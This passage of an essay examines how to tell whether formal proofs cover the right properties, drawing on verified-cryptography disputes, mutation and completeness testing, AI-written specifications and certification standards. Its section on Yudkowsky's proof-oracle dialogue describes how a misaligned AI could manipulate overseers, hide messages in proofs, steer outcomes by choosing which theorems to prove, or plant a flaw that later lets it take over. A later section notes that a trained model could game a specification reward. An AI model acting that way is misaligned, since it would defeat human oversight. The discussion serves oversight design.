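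Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan 2026). He wrote that verified libraries can still have bugs, and that Cryspen documents which modules and properties it has proved. Not all of libcrux is verified, and the proofs rely on the Rust compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries. Cryspen also doesn't prove that the compiled program is free of *side channels*, such as timing differences that reveal a secret key. Bhargavan acknowledged two of the reported bugs, both in unverified code, and said that one, in the fallback routine, was his own mistake. He wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

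Kobeissi accepted the invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one false lemma. A lemma is a smaller theorem that engineers use to prove a larger one.

One of the specification errors is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM decompression takes a number of *d* bits, multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, one adds half the divisor before dividing and drops the remainder, so the specification should add half of 2^*d*. Instead it adds 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. That number is correct for the compression formula just above, where the divisor is 3,329. When *d* is 1, decompressing zero should give zero, but by the specification it gives 1,664 / 2 = 832. (Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for five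 values of *d*, which is slightly too strong. When *d* is 11, both turn zero into zero.)

The other specification error leaves out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. In both cases the running Rust code was right, so neither error corrupted anyone's messages. A proof that the code matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistakes, but Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them.

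The false lemma is that certain 12-bit numbers, which can range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but a comment in the file described its status as "Lax" and the build skipped its proofs by default. A full run of the checker would have rejected the lemma. Someone reading the documentation would have relied on a proof that the checker had never accepted, so this is not strictly a case of a correct proof that missed something.

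Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reruns verification automatically and that every proposed change must reverify all the code. Symbolic Software reports that the build skips a group of slow modules by default, and that nothing in the repository turns those checks on. These accounts conflict, but Symbolic Software gives file names and line numbers, so an outsider can check its version. De Moura argues that trying to prove something exposes wrong assumptions, but this works only if the checker runs.

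Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) then reported three more errors, all in the ML-DSA code. In two cases, the running code violated the standard. The third error was a wrong specification of multiplication. According to the firm, it made the proofs about a version for certain Intel processors unsound, meaning they could support false conclusions.

The latest revision of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), dated 25 June 2026, counts 13 bugs. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specification and proof code that Kobeissi places inside the verified boundary. By the classification in the table, the nine are mainly unverified components, and the four are wrong specifications or proofs. Kobeissi now uses "verification theatre" for any gap between what people claim about verification and what they have verified.

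Whether the four contradict Bhargavan depends on what counts as "verified code". He wrote his reply before Kobeissi published them, and the running code was correct in at least the two ML-KEM specification errors, so his sentence, read narrowly, is still true of those two. But Kobeissi has the stronger case on what was proved, because a proof against a wrong specification doesn't establish what users care about, and the documentation described a proof as finished when the build had skipped the check.

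His evidence for bad faith is much weaker. Symbolic Software calls the gap between Cryspen's claims and its code "a choice". But by its own account, a developer copied the false lemma from a neighboring function and forgot to change a number. It explains the wrong rounding constant in a similar way, so both errors were oversights. Someone did choose the build settings, but skipping slow checks by default saves time, and nothing in the posts shows that anyone meant to deceive users.

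Both sides have money at stake. Cryspen's business depends on people trusting verified software. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and has released hpke-ng, a competitor to Cryspen's hpke-rs that it advertises as faster in 43 of 62 comparisons. These interests are a reason to be careful with each side's description of the other, but they don't affect the arithmetic in the rounding formula.

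The company names can also confuse readers. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced CE Labs on 25 June as a cryptographic engineering spin-off, while Bhargavan stayed to lead Cryspen. Later copies of Kobeissi's posts call the company CE Labs throughout, even when describing events in February, before the spin-off was announced.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified cryptographic code of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed considerably in how they documented the scope of their proofs, whether they ran the proofs automatically and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. An overseer can ask about all three without understanding cryptography.

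### Wi-Fi and three distributed systems

The best-known example of an unstated property comes from Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it and the access point exchange four messages to confirm that they both know the password and to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this "four-way handshake" keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. Their proof covered only the protocol and did not cover the software in any particular device.

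Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, broke WPA2 without contradicting either result. They showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic. Every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack.

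The attacker never learned the key and never impersonated anyone during the handshake, so both theorems remained true. Vanhoef and Piessens explain that the proofs didn't model key installation. The handshake had been in use for about 14 years, but nobody had listed "a device never installs the same key twice" as a safety property to prove.

Most of the bugs found in another study from the same year came from unverified components. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs in which several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data. Code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

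Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim", a layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. A proof might assume, for instance, that the shim delivers each message intact, and the shim sometimes broke such assumptions. Three more bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified distributed protocols, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

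Fonseca and colleagues count the shim as part of the trusted base because the proofs depend on it. An overseer would do better to treat it as an unverified component, because a project usually can't do much about the processor or the compiler, but it writes its own shim and could try to prove theorems about it. Fonseca and colleagues also built a toolkit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, which could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

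### Cost and oversight

For most of the history of verification, the effort of writing proofs could by itself explain why a theorem was missing. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) notes that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and implementing the kernel, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. When proofs take that much work, engineers prove theorems about the core of a system and leave the shim or the archive parser for later.

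AI is reducing the work needed to prove theorems about software. The ImperialViolet post presents a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and states a theorem about a function that builds a decoding table. Several language models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota that comes with a $20 monthly subscription, although they had to change the function's code. In a larger project that Lean describes, Ilya Sergey verified part of the Move programming language in 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Humans still had to come up with the new proof strategies.

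ImperialViolet warns, though, that the effort of proof may grow quickly in larger systems. Even a proof that takes little effort doesn't help with a property that nobody thought of. But engineers can measure how much behavior their properties leave unconstrained, and AI systems can also write specifications.

The Zstandard theorem shows how easily a theorem can leave a gap. Its four parts include statements that the table has the right size and that every decoding step leads to a valid entry, but all four assume that the function produces a table. A function that always returned nothing would therefore satisfy the theorem, just as the idle pump satisfies nearly every pump property. The author also tests the function against three sample tables from the official description of the format, and such a function would fail those tests.

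### How well has the verified code held up?

The verified parts of these systems have a very good record. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and used it to look for disagreements between compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. As kirancodes recalls, Csmith exposed bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization stages. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, and they found optimization bugs in every other compiler they tested.

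Bhargavan describes a similar pattern in HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its engineers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which their tools generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The library also has about 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, about 1% of the length of the generated code. In nine years, the team twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the stubs. Bhargavan is describing his own project, but he includes its failures, and his account fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in systems that other people built.

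There is also independent evidence for libcrux. The blogger bshastry gave several implementations of ML-KEM the same inputs and found no differences in behavior in about 10 million runs that included libcrux. This is what one would expect if Kobeissi is right that the ML-KEM specification was wrong and the running code was correct. The comparison doesn't cover hpke-rs, where Kobeissi found some of his most serious bugs, and matching outputs can't rule out side channels.

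Most of this software had an exact description of what it should do, an advantage that other systems lack. A compiler must preserve the meaning of a program, and a cryptographic library must follow a published standard. De Moura acknowledges that zlib, which has a clear official description and processes its data one step at a time, is simpler than a database or a distributed system. The FDA's pump requirements were much harder to work from because some were too vague to verify.

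## How can one tell whether enough properties have been proved?

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that her program correctly sorts lists of numbers. She might start by proving that the output is always in order, with no number larger than the next. But a program that always returns an empty list has this property too, since an empty list has nothing out of order. So does a program that ignores its input and returns 1, 2, 3.

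She can exclude both programs by adding a second property, that the output contains each number exactly as many times as the input does. For the input 3, 1, 3, the output must then contain one 1 and two 3s, and the only way to put those in order is 1, 3, 3. For any input, the smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on, so the two properties together determine the whole output.

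A specification is *complete* if any two programs that satisfy it give the same output on every input. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a complete specification "strong" and call a specification "weak" if it allows several outputs for some input. They also require a strong specification to allow at least one input, and at least one output for each input. Otherwise, a specification that no program could satisfy would count as complete, because no two programs could satisfy it and give different outputs.

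An incomplete specification can be acceptable. Suppose a hospital uses the program to sort patients by when their next dose is due. If two patients are due at the same time, the two properties allow either order. The specification is therefore incomplete, but the nurses may not mind which patient is listed first.

Even a complete specification leaves much of a program's behavior unspecified. A program could sort a list by trying every possible order until it found the right one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders, so a computer that tried a billion a second could take 77 years, but the program would still satisfy both properties. It could also use far too much memory, or secretly send a copy of the list to a stranger. Engineers can prove properties about time, memory and leaks, but they have to state them separately. A complete specification can also be wrong,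 as it would be if the programmer had written "from largest to smallest" by mistake.

### Does the specification fix the output?

One way to test for completeness is to check whether the specification alone ever allows two different outputs for the same input. The DafnyCert tool does this for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It generates a short program that calls the original program twice on the same input, then runs Dafny to try to prove that the two outputs are equal. Dafny verifies such calls using only the specification of the program being called, never its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows a single output. For the sorting program, the proof is possible from both properties together but not from the first alone, which would allow one call to return 1, 3, 3 and the other to return an empty list.

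Dafny may fail to prove that a specification is complete even when it is. If Dafny finds no proof, DafnyCert looks for a second program that Dafny verifies against the same specification but that gives a different output on some input, which would show that the specification is incomplete. One program in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole calculation with "return 0", and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

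This specification came from a public collection, where its label was "strong". Silva and colleagues checked 3,910 programs from two such collections and found that wrong labels were common. In one collection, people had labeled the specifications by hand. The researchers disagreed with 20 of those 218 labels, and in 19 cases a specification labeled strong was actually weak. In the other, a language model had written the specifications, some of them intended to be strong. Among files that contained a single program, 70% of the specifications labeled strong were weak. (Some of these disagreements may be harmless. The original labels were about whether a specification matched its task, and some tasks have several right answers.)

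Other researchers have used the same test while a specification is being written. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent looks for weak spots in specifications that have already passed verification. The agent can call a tool that checks whether the specification determines what a function returns.

Hardware engineers were using a similar test years earlier. Kühne, Große and Drechsler, in *Property Analysis and Design Understanding in a Quality-Driven Bounded Model Checking Flow*, describe a check of whether the properties fix the value of each circuit output in every possible situation. If they don't, the check gives the engineer an example of a situation they leave open. Buettner and Siegel (2007), writing for a verification company, argue that a set of properties should be "gap-free" in this sense. By their definition, verification is complete only when every output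 has its *intended* value at every point in time. A person still has to judge whether the values are the intended ones, because a tool can confirm only that the properties fix them.

A set of properties can pass this test and still leave some behavior undefined. Haedicke, Große and Drechsler, in *A Guiding Coverage Metric for Formal Verification*, give the example of a small memory circuit that can replace one bit of the data with a parity bit, which helps to detect errors. Three properties seemed to determine the circuit's output in every situation. But one of them specified only that the circuit stores "parity" in that bit, and no property defined how the circuit calculates parity. Haedicke and colleagues therefore count a property that relies on an internal signal only to the extent that other properties determine that signal. By this measure, the three properties covered 50% of the circuit's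 behavior. Adding a fourth property, for odd parity, raised this to 75%, and a fifth, for even parity, raised it to 100%.

A stricter test, from *Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999), is to turn the specification into a model of the behavior it allows and compare that with a model of the design. The comparison uses four criteria, each for a different kind of mismatch. If there are no mismatches, the specification describes the design fully, and the engineer can stop adding properties. A specification often doesn't need to be this complete. To pass, for example, the hospital's specification would have to specify the order of patients who are due at the same time.

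### Breaking the program on purpose

In *mutation*, an engineer makes a small change to the program's code and tries all the proofs again. If the program now behaves differently but every proof still goes through, no proved property constrains the behavior she changed.

Suppose the sorting program builds its output one number at a time. It inserts each new number just before the first larger number already in the output, or at the end if there isn't one. The table shows the effect of two mutations:

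| Mutation | Output for 3, 1, 3 | Is the output in order? | Same numbers, equally often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Skip any number that is already in the output | 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| Insert before the first *smaller* number | 3, 3, 1 | No | Yes |

Each property catches one of the mutations. If the programmer had proved only that the output is in order, the first mutation would have survived, and she would have learned that her specification lets the program lose numbers.

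Some mutations survive only because they don't change the program's behavior, and these don't indicate a gap in the specification. For example, if the program inserts each number before the first number that is larger *or equal*, both proofs still go through, and the output for any list of numbers is the same as before. But when the program sorts patients, the same mutation reverses the order of those who are due at the same time. To tell the two cases apart, DafnyCert runs the original and the mutated program on a sample of inputs and compares the outputs.

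Engineers often report the percentage of mutations that make a proof fail. This percentage can overstate how thoroughly the properties specify the program, because a proof can fail when the property is still true but the verifier can't find a new proof. The number of possible mutations can also be huge, which Haedicke and colleagues consider the main problem with the method. Silva and colleagues reduced the work by choosing the most useful kinds of mutation. These produced fewer than a quarter of all the mutations on a sample of programs, but still exposed 92% of 2,841 weak specifications in a separate set.

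A version that takes less work changes the output instead of the program. *Spec-Harness* (2026) takes correct outputs, creates up to five wrong ones from each, and measures how many of them the specification rejects. For the sorting program, it might change 1, 3, 3 to 1, 3, 4. The paper points out that checking only whether a specification accepts correct outputs isn't enough, because a specification that accepts everything would get a perfect score.

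Mutation has also exposed gaps in serious verified software. Silva and colleagues report that the tool IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

An overseer who has the pump's code could use mutation to find a gap in the manufacturer's seven proofs. Suppose the flawed pump blocks bolus doses during most alarms but not during the low-battery alarm. She deletes the blocking code and runs the proofs again. All seven still succeed, so she knows they don't cover boluses during alarms and can ask for a proof that does. But if the engineers had forgotten to write the blocking code, she would have had nothing to delete. The test for completeness would find the gap either way, because the seven properties don't specify what the pump does when a patient presses the button during an alarm.

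### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

The program that returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order" vacuously, because its output has no numbers to compare. The idle pump satisfies the alarm property in the same way. A tool can detect vacuous cases that a reader of the proofs may miss.

Chockler and colleagues describe replacing part of the property with something that is always true or always false, then checking whether the property still holds. For example, the property might be "if the reservoir empties during an infusion, an alarm eventually sounds". Replacing the part about the alarm with a statement that is always false gives "if the reservoir empties during an infusion, something impossible happens", which means "the reservoir never empties during an infusion". This is false of a working pump, so the alarm matters to the original property there, but it is true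 of the idle pump, which therefore satisfied the original property only vacuously.

Chockler and colleagues also use vacuity to improve mutation. Many useful mutations remove behavior from a design, but this can never break a property that applies to every run, since all the remaining runs already satisfied it. If an engineer deletes the pump's pause function, the property "if an infusion stays paused too long, an alert eventually sounds" still holds. An engineer who checked only whether proofs fail might conclude that no property concerns pausing. But the property now holds vacuously, because no infusion is ever paused. It didn't hold vacuously before the deletion, so the specification does cover pausing. If none of the properties had become vacuous, the engineer would have reason to think that the specification didn't cover it.

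### Generating the missing property

A tool can suggest further properties by looking for statements that are true of the program but don't follow from the specification. If the programmer has proved only that the output is in order, the tool might suggest "the output has as many numbers as the input". She then has to decide whether she wants this to be true. If she does, she adds it to the specification; otherwise, she has found a bug. For the flawed pump, a tool might generate "if the patient presses the button during a low-battery alarm, the pump gives a bolus".

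Kühne and colleagues built a tool of this kind for circuits. The engineer names a behavior, such as "the unit writes to memory". The tool finds one run in which this happens and records the signals that could have influenced it. It then drops the conditions that make no difference. The result is a general statement about when the behavior occurs that is true of the circuit by construction.

Engineers tried a completeness check on a unit that connects a processor to memory. Their first property described what happens when the processor requests a read while the unit is idle. The check then found a situation that the property didn't cover, in which the unit was already reading and a write was waiting. For this situation, the tool generated the property that the unit continues the read until the memory acknowledges it. The engineers judged this behavior correct and added the property to the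 specification.

This kind of tool can help people find properties they hadn't thought of. If it generates "when the clock goes back an hour, the pump repeats that hour's doses", nobody on the hospital's committee needs to have thought of clock changes beforehand. But a large program has an enormous number of true properties, most of them dull, and somebody has to read the ones the tool generates.

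### How complete are specifications written by AI?

When the same AI system writes a program and its specification, a proof shows only that the two agree. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how good the specifications are.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, gave language models 189 programming tasks and asked for specifications in Lean. They compared each one with a reference specification that people had reviewed, using proofs where they could find them and tests where they couldn't. To pass, a specification had to allow exactly the same programs as the reference. The best model, OpenAI's o3, managed this on its first attempt for 52.3% of the tasks. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of them. (Ye and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it excludes every wrong program and "complete" if it excludes no right one, so their "soundness" is closer to what completeness means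 here.)

Later models have done much better on similar tasks. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, trained a fairly small open model to write Lean specifications, rewarding it when its specifications gave the right verdict on test cases. It scored 84.5% on the VERINA tasks with one attempt each, although differences in scoring may account for some of the improvement over o3. For 84.3% of the paper's own 300 problems, at least one of the model's four attempts passed the tests and satisfied other language models acting as judges. Those checks miss some errors. The reference solutions to the 300 problems, also written by AI models, had passed the same kinds of checks, but experts found mistakes in 21 of them. In nine cases, the specification was based on a misreading of the problem.

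*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications that language models wrote for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The tests were the official test cases and "hacks", which are inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, other leading models for 51% to 58%, and open models for less than 26%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code. Adding more tests steadily lowered the scores, so even the best result may be too high. A language model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

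Ordinary software is harder to specify than competition problems, which are short and have precise descriptions. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, took 420 functions from 121 open-source projects and created about two dozen faulty versions of each. They counted a specification as correct if the original function never violated it in tests, and as complete if every faulty version also violated it. On a single attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct specifications 62.9% of the time but complete ones only 20.7% of the time. GPT-5 scored 48.3% and 25.5%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

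Zhang and Zhai also looked at 50 cases in which a correct specification had failed to catch a faulty version. In 78% of them, the specification did not describe the function's return value fully enough. It might give the result's type or a rough range, but not how the result depended on the input. This is the same kind of gap as in the ladder example.

The largest of these studies is *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13,716 AI-generated files for 762 tasks. Each file contained a program, a specification and a proof. Of the files that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks: the specification wasn't trivial, gave the right verdict on test cases, and was provably equivalent to a reference. In one example, a program had to pick a shortest list from a collection. The specification required the right length but didn't require that the list come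 from the collection, much like a sorting specification that doesn't mention the input.

Many of the specifications outside the 42.3% failed only because the verifier couldn't prove that they were equivalent to the reference, and sometimes the reference itself was defective. The researchers picked out 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 AI specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

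### What a perfect score can miss

A presenter who knows how an overseer measures coverage can get a high score with properties that constrain the program very little. Suppose the overseer counts how many mutations the proofs catch. The presenter of a sorting program could prove "for the input 3, 1, 3, the output is 1, 3, 3", which catches both mutations in the table. A few dozen examples like this might catch nearly every mutation the overseer tries. But a program that gave the right output for those inputs and an empty list for all others would satisfy all of these examples.

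The overseer could also require the specification to be complete. The presenter could then prove that "the output is whatever the following procedure returns", followed by a copy of the program's own code. This fixes every output, and any mutation that changes the program's output will break the proof. But a program that sorted incorrectly could also be proved to match a copy of its own code. If the manufacturer of the flawed pump did this, its specification would include the fault with the low-battery alarm, but the overseer would have to find it among 100,000 lines, which is the work the proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

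Researchers who train AI systems to write specifications have to watch for the same tricks. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards a model for specifications that reject wrong outputs. If the model could predict which wrong outputs it would face, it could earn the reward by excluding only those. In *AuXSpec*, judges reject specifications that merely restate an algorithm. An overseer can partly protect herself by choosing her mutations only after receiving the properties, and by insisting on properties short enough to read. Using several measures also helps. Chockler and colleagues conclude from years of experience with testing hardware that no single measure of coverage can be absolute.

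None of these measures will find a requirement that is missing from both the program and the specification. Suppose the pump has no sensor for air in the line, so a bubble can reach a patient without setting off an alarm. The overseer has no air-detection code to mutate. The specification could fix every output for every input without mentioning air, because air isn't one of the pump's inputs. A tool that generates properties from the code couldn't express the missing requirement. The pump could score 100% on every measure, and finding the omission would still take someone who knows how infusions go wrong.

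## Who should decide which theorems are proved?

An infusion pump's manufacturer knows its code and nurses know how infusions go wrong, but neither alone knows enough to write a complete list of properties to prove. A presenter and an overseer can divide the job in three ways: the presenter writes the list, the overseer writes it, or the presenter proposes properties and the overseer decides which to include.

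A presenter who writes the list of theorems can draw on knowledge that nobody else has. Her engineers may know that the dosing schedule depends on the clock, which the hospital's committee has never considered. But she also has reasons, not necessarily sinister, to leave theorems out. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) suggests that companies have verified so little software partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs. The same incentive affects which properties a company chooses to prove. A manufacturer will more readily pay for a proof that prevents warranty claims than for one that prevents an injury nobody would trace to the pump.

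### An AI that proves only what people ask

If the overseer writes the list of theorems, the presenter loses this influence. Yudkowsky takes this idea to its extreme in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on Arbital. Its characters, Alice and Bob, discuss how to get useful work out of an AI that is far more intelligent than people and may not share their goals.

Alice first suggests an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it could manipulate whoever reads the answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits, used to say which of two policies is better, and he replies that the AI could still steer the future by its choice. In Alice's last and much stricter design, people choose the theorems beforehand, and the AI may output only proofs of them in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier checks the proof, outputs a 0 or a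 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work.

The design is safer because the AI doesn't choose the question and can't make the verifier accept a false answer. It also keeps people from reading the proof, because a theorem has many valid proofs and an AI could pick one whose text carried a message.

The AI would still have some influence if it could decide which theorems to prove. As a commenter on the dialogue noted, an AI can cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. With ten true theorems on the list, it could produce any of 1,024 patterns of ones and zeros, and with forty, more than a trillion. The overseer could reduce this to two outcomes by having the verifier output a 1 only if the AI proves every theorem on the list. But then the whole exercise would fail if the AI couldn't prove one very hard theorem.

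Bob's main objection is that the safe design is useless. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and says most of the work there is thinking up theorems, not proving them. The researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is provable. He estimates that if they had always had Alice's machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by a week or a month.

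Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems. Bob says this would worry him a lot, because an AI that proposes a framework and proves things about it could hide a flaw that later lets it take over. Letting the AI choose what to prove gives it back many ways to influence people.

These objections are stronger when the overseer knows less. People have used infusion pumps for decades, and the FDA could write a long list of requirements for one. An overseer of a new kind of AI system has much less experience, so Bob's complaint is stronger in her case. She also has more reason to fear suggestions. If someone suggests checking what a pump does when the clocks go back, a nurse can see why that matters without trusting whoever suggested it. People may be unable to judge a suggested theorem about a new AI design this way.

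### Security certificates and aircraft software

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, lets both vendors and customers list requirements. It is still in use, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the fifth edition of its first part. The previous version, Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), describes the two main documents. A *Security Target* sets out the requirements for one product. The vendor writes it and an evaluator reviews it, according to the trade magazine Network Computing. A *Protection Profile* sets out the requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems, so that groups of customers and technical experts can state what they need. A vendor may base its Security Target on a Protection Profile or write it from scratch.

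The evaluator checks that the requirements would counter the listed threats and that the product meets those requirements. But the standard calls the definition of the security problem "axiomatic", meaning that how anyone arrived at the threats is outside its scope. Evaluators also accept, without testing, the stated assumptions about a product's surroundings, such as that users won't write down their passwords. If pump manufacturers had this freedom, a manufacturer could assume that nurses always take away the patient's button when an alarm sounds. An evaluator might reject the assumption as unrealistic, but if she accepted it, the fault with bolus doses would no longer count against the pump.

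The Windows 2000 evaluation shows how much depends on the list. In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4), the fourth of seven levels. Microsoft "heavily touted" the result, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). A higher level means that the evaluator examined the product more rigorously, not that the product offers more protection. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), about a later Windows evaluation, argues that the Protection Profile is what really matters.

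Windows 2000 was certified against the Controlled Access Protection Profile. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* quotes the profile's description of its intended users, "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile covered accidental or casual attempts to break in and explicitly excluded determined, well-funded attackers. A company that connected its computers to the internet had to worry about those attackers, so it could easily have read too much into an accurate certificate.

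The METU course page also dismisses EAL4 as a lot of paperwork from which a buyer learns nothing about the software's quality, which seems too harsh. Network Computing describes EAL4 as an in-depth examination of a product's components that includes a search for vulnerabilities. But even a perfect examination against this profile wouldn't have shown whether Windows could resist a determined attacker.

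The profile describes the environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called this wording very unfortunate. He thought the Common Criteria community was so worried about making assurance look impossibly difficult that it had drifted into "grade inflation". In a second message the same day, Shapiro recalled that the people who wrote the profile had said its requirements could support EAL3 at most, so he couldn't see how Windows had received EAL4. But he warned readers not to jump to conclusions, because Microsoft had added requirements that he hadn't examined.

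Microsoft doesn't deserve all the blame. A comment on Schneier's *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* notes that many government customers required products to meet this profile. The list therefore came from the buyers' side, but it could still mislead other buyers, whose needs were different. Those buyers could in principle have written their own profile, but Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, explains that profiles are optional, take independent groups a lot of time and effort, and hadn't caught on as expected.

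Aviation makes it harder to leave something off the list unnoticed. Software engineers don't start with a blank page, because the requirements for the whole aircraft system, including its safety requirements, come from outside the software process, as *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains. The engineers turn these into more and more detailed requirements for the code. Since 2011, the certification standard, DO-178C, has let them replace some tests with proofs, under a supplement called DO-333. Tests have to meet targets for how much of the code they exercise, which makes no sense for proofs. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four activities that DO-333 requires instead:

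- The engineers show that they have verified every requirement, and they justify every assumption behind the proofs.
- They show that the requirements are complete, in that they specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output.
- They show that no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
- They look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

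The last two help against a selective list because they start from the code. If a pump manufacturer had to follow these rules and left clock changes off its list, the analysis of inputs and outputs would show that the timing of doses depends on the clock, and someone would have to explain the omission. But Moy and colleagues say that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements, and the pump's missing air sensor would still go unnoticed.

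Airbus also fixes its list early. An engineer writes the detailed requirements as formulas during the design stage, before anyone writes the code, so nobody can choose formulas to suit the results. A proof tool later checks the code against the formulas. The higher-level requirements stay informal, and Airbus tests those.

This approach has a good record. Moy and colleagues reported that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous version of the standard came out in 1992. That record mostly reflects testing, though, because the permission to use proofs was new, and it excludes accidents in which software correctly implemented a bad requirement. The approach is also expensive. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

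### Fixing the list in advance

An overseer can use the presenter's knowledge without giving up control of the list. She should write her own properties first, so the presenter's ideas don't limit hers, and then ask for suggestions. She can add any that seem useful but shouldn't delete her own properties in exchange. The presenter could still waste her time with unhelpful suggestions, but couldn't remove an awkward property from the list.

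The overseer also has to stop the list from changing once results come in. The manufacturer of the flawed pump can prove seven of the ten properties. If she can get the other three quietly removed, she has proved seven out of seven. Four rules would make this difficult:

1. The overseer fixes and publishes the list before anyone knows the results.
2. The presenter reports one of three results for every entry: a proof, a refutation or "not settled".
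3. She logs every attempt, including those she abandons, with the tools and the time she used.
4. Anyone who changes an entry publishes the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and what people had learned about the old version by then.

Under these rules, part of the flawed pump's file might look like this:

| Entry | Result | Log |
|---|---|---|
| The flow never exceeds the maximum rate | Proved | Second attempt, after 3 hours |
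| The pump never gives a bolus while an alarm is sounding | Refuted | Recorded run with a bolus during the low-battery alarm |
| The motor never runs while a sensor reports a blocked line | Not settled | Two attempts, abandoned after 60 hours |
| If the reservoir empties during an infusion, an alarm eventually sounds | Not settled | No attempt, because the model leaves out the volume calculation |
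| The self-test eventually ends | Proved | Changed from "ends within ten seconds", which was not settled after 20 hours |

The hospital learns much more from this than from a file of seven proofs. It knows about one fault for certain, and it can ask why nobody modeled the volume calculation. It can also see that the manufacturer replaced a deadline with the word "eventually", and decide whether that matters.

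An overseer can check a refutation as well as a proof. To refute a safety property, a recorded run that violates it is enough. To refute a liveness property such as the reservoir alarm, the presenter can show a run in which the reservoir empties and the pump then returns to an earlier state without sounding an alarm. The presenter must also prove that the pump can repeat this loop forever.

A report of "not settled" is the weak point of the procedure, because nobody can check it. A manufacturer who has found a run with a bolus during an alarm could hide it and report that her attempts failed. How much an unsettled property should worry the overseer depends on how good the manufacturer's prover is, which the log helps the overseer judge. The overseer would do better still to run the prover on her own computers, because the log would then include every attempt made there. The manufacturer could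 still have tried all ten properties in private beforehand. It therefore matters who writes the list, because a list can look as though it was fixed in advance even if its author already knew every answer.

The list of theorems should be open to change after it is published. Engineers often find out what a property should have said only when they try to prove it, and a published formula may turn out to have the wrong units. The overseer may also have written a poor list. If the changes are published too, people can correct these mistakes while others check that no one is removing inconvenient theorems.

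### AI systems that write the list

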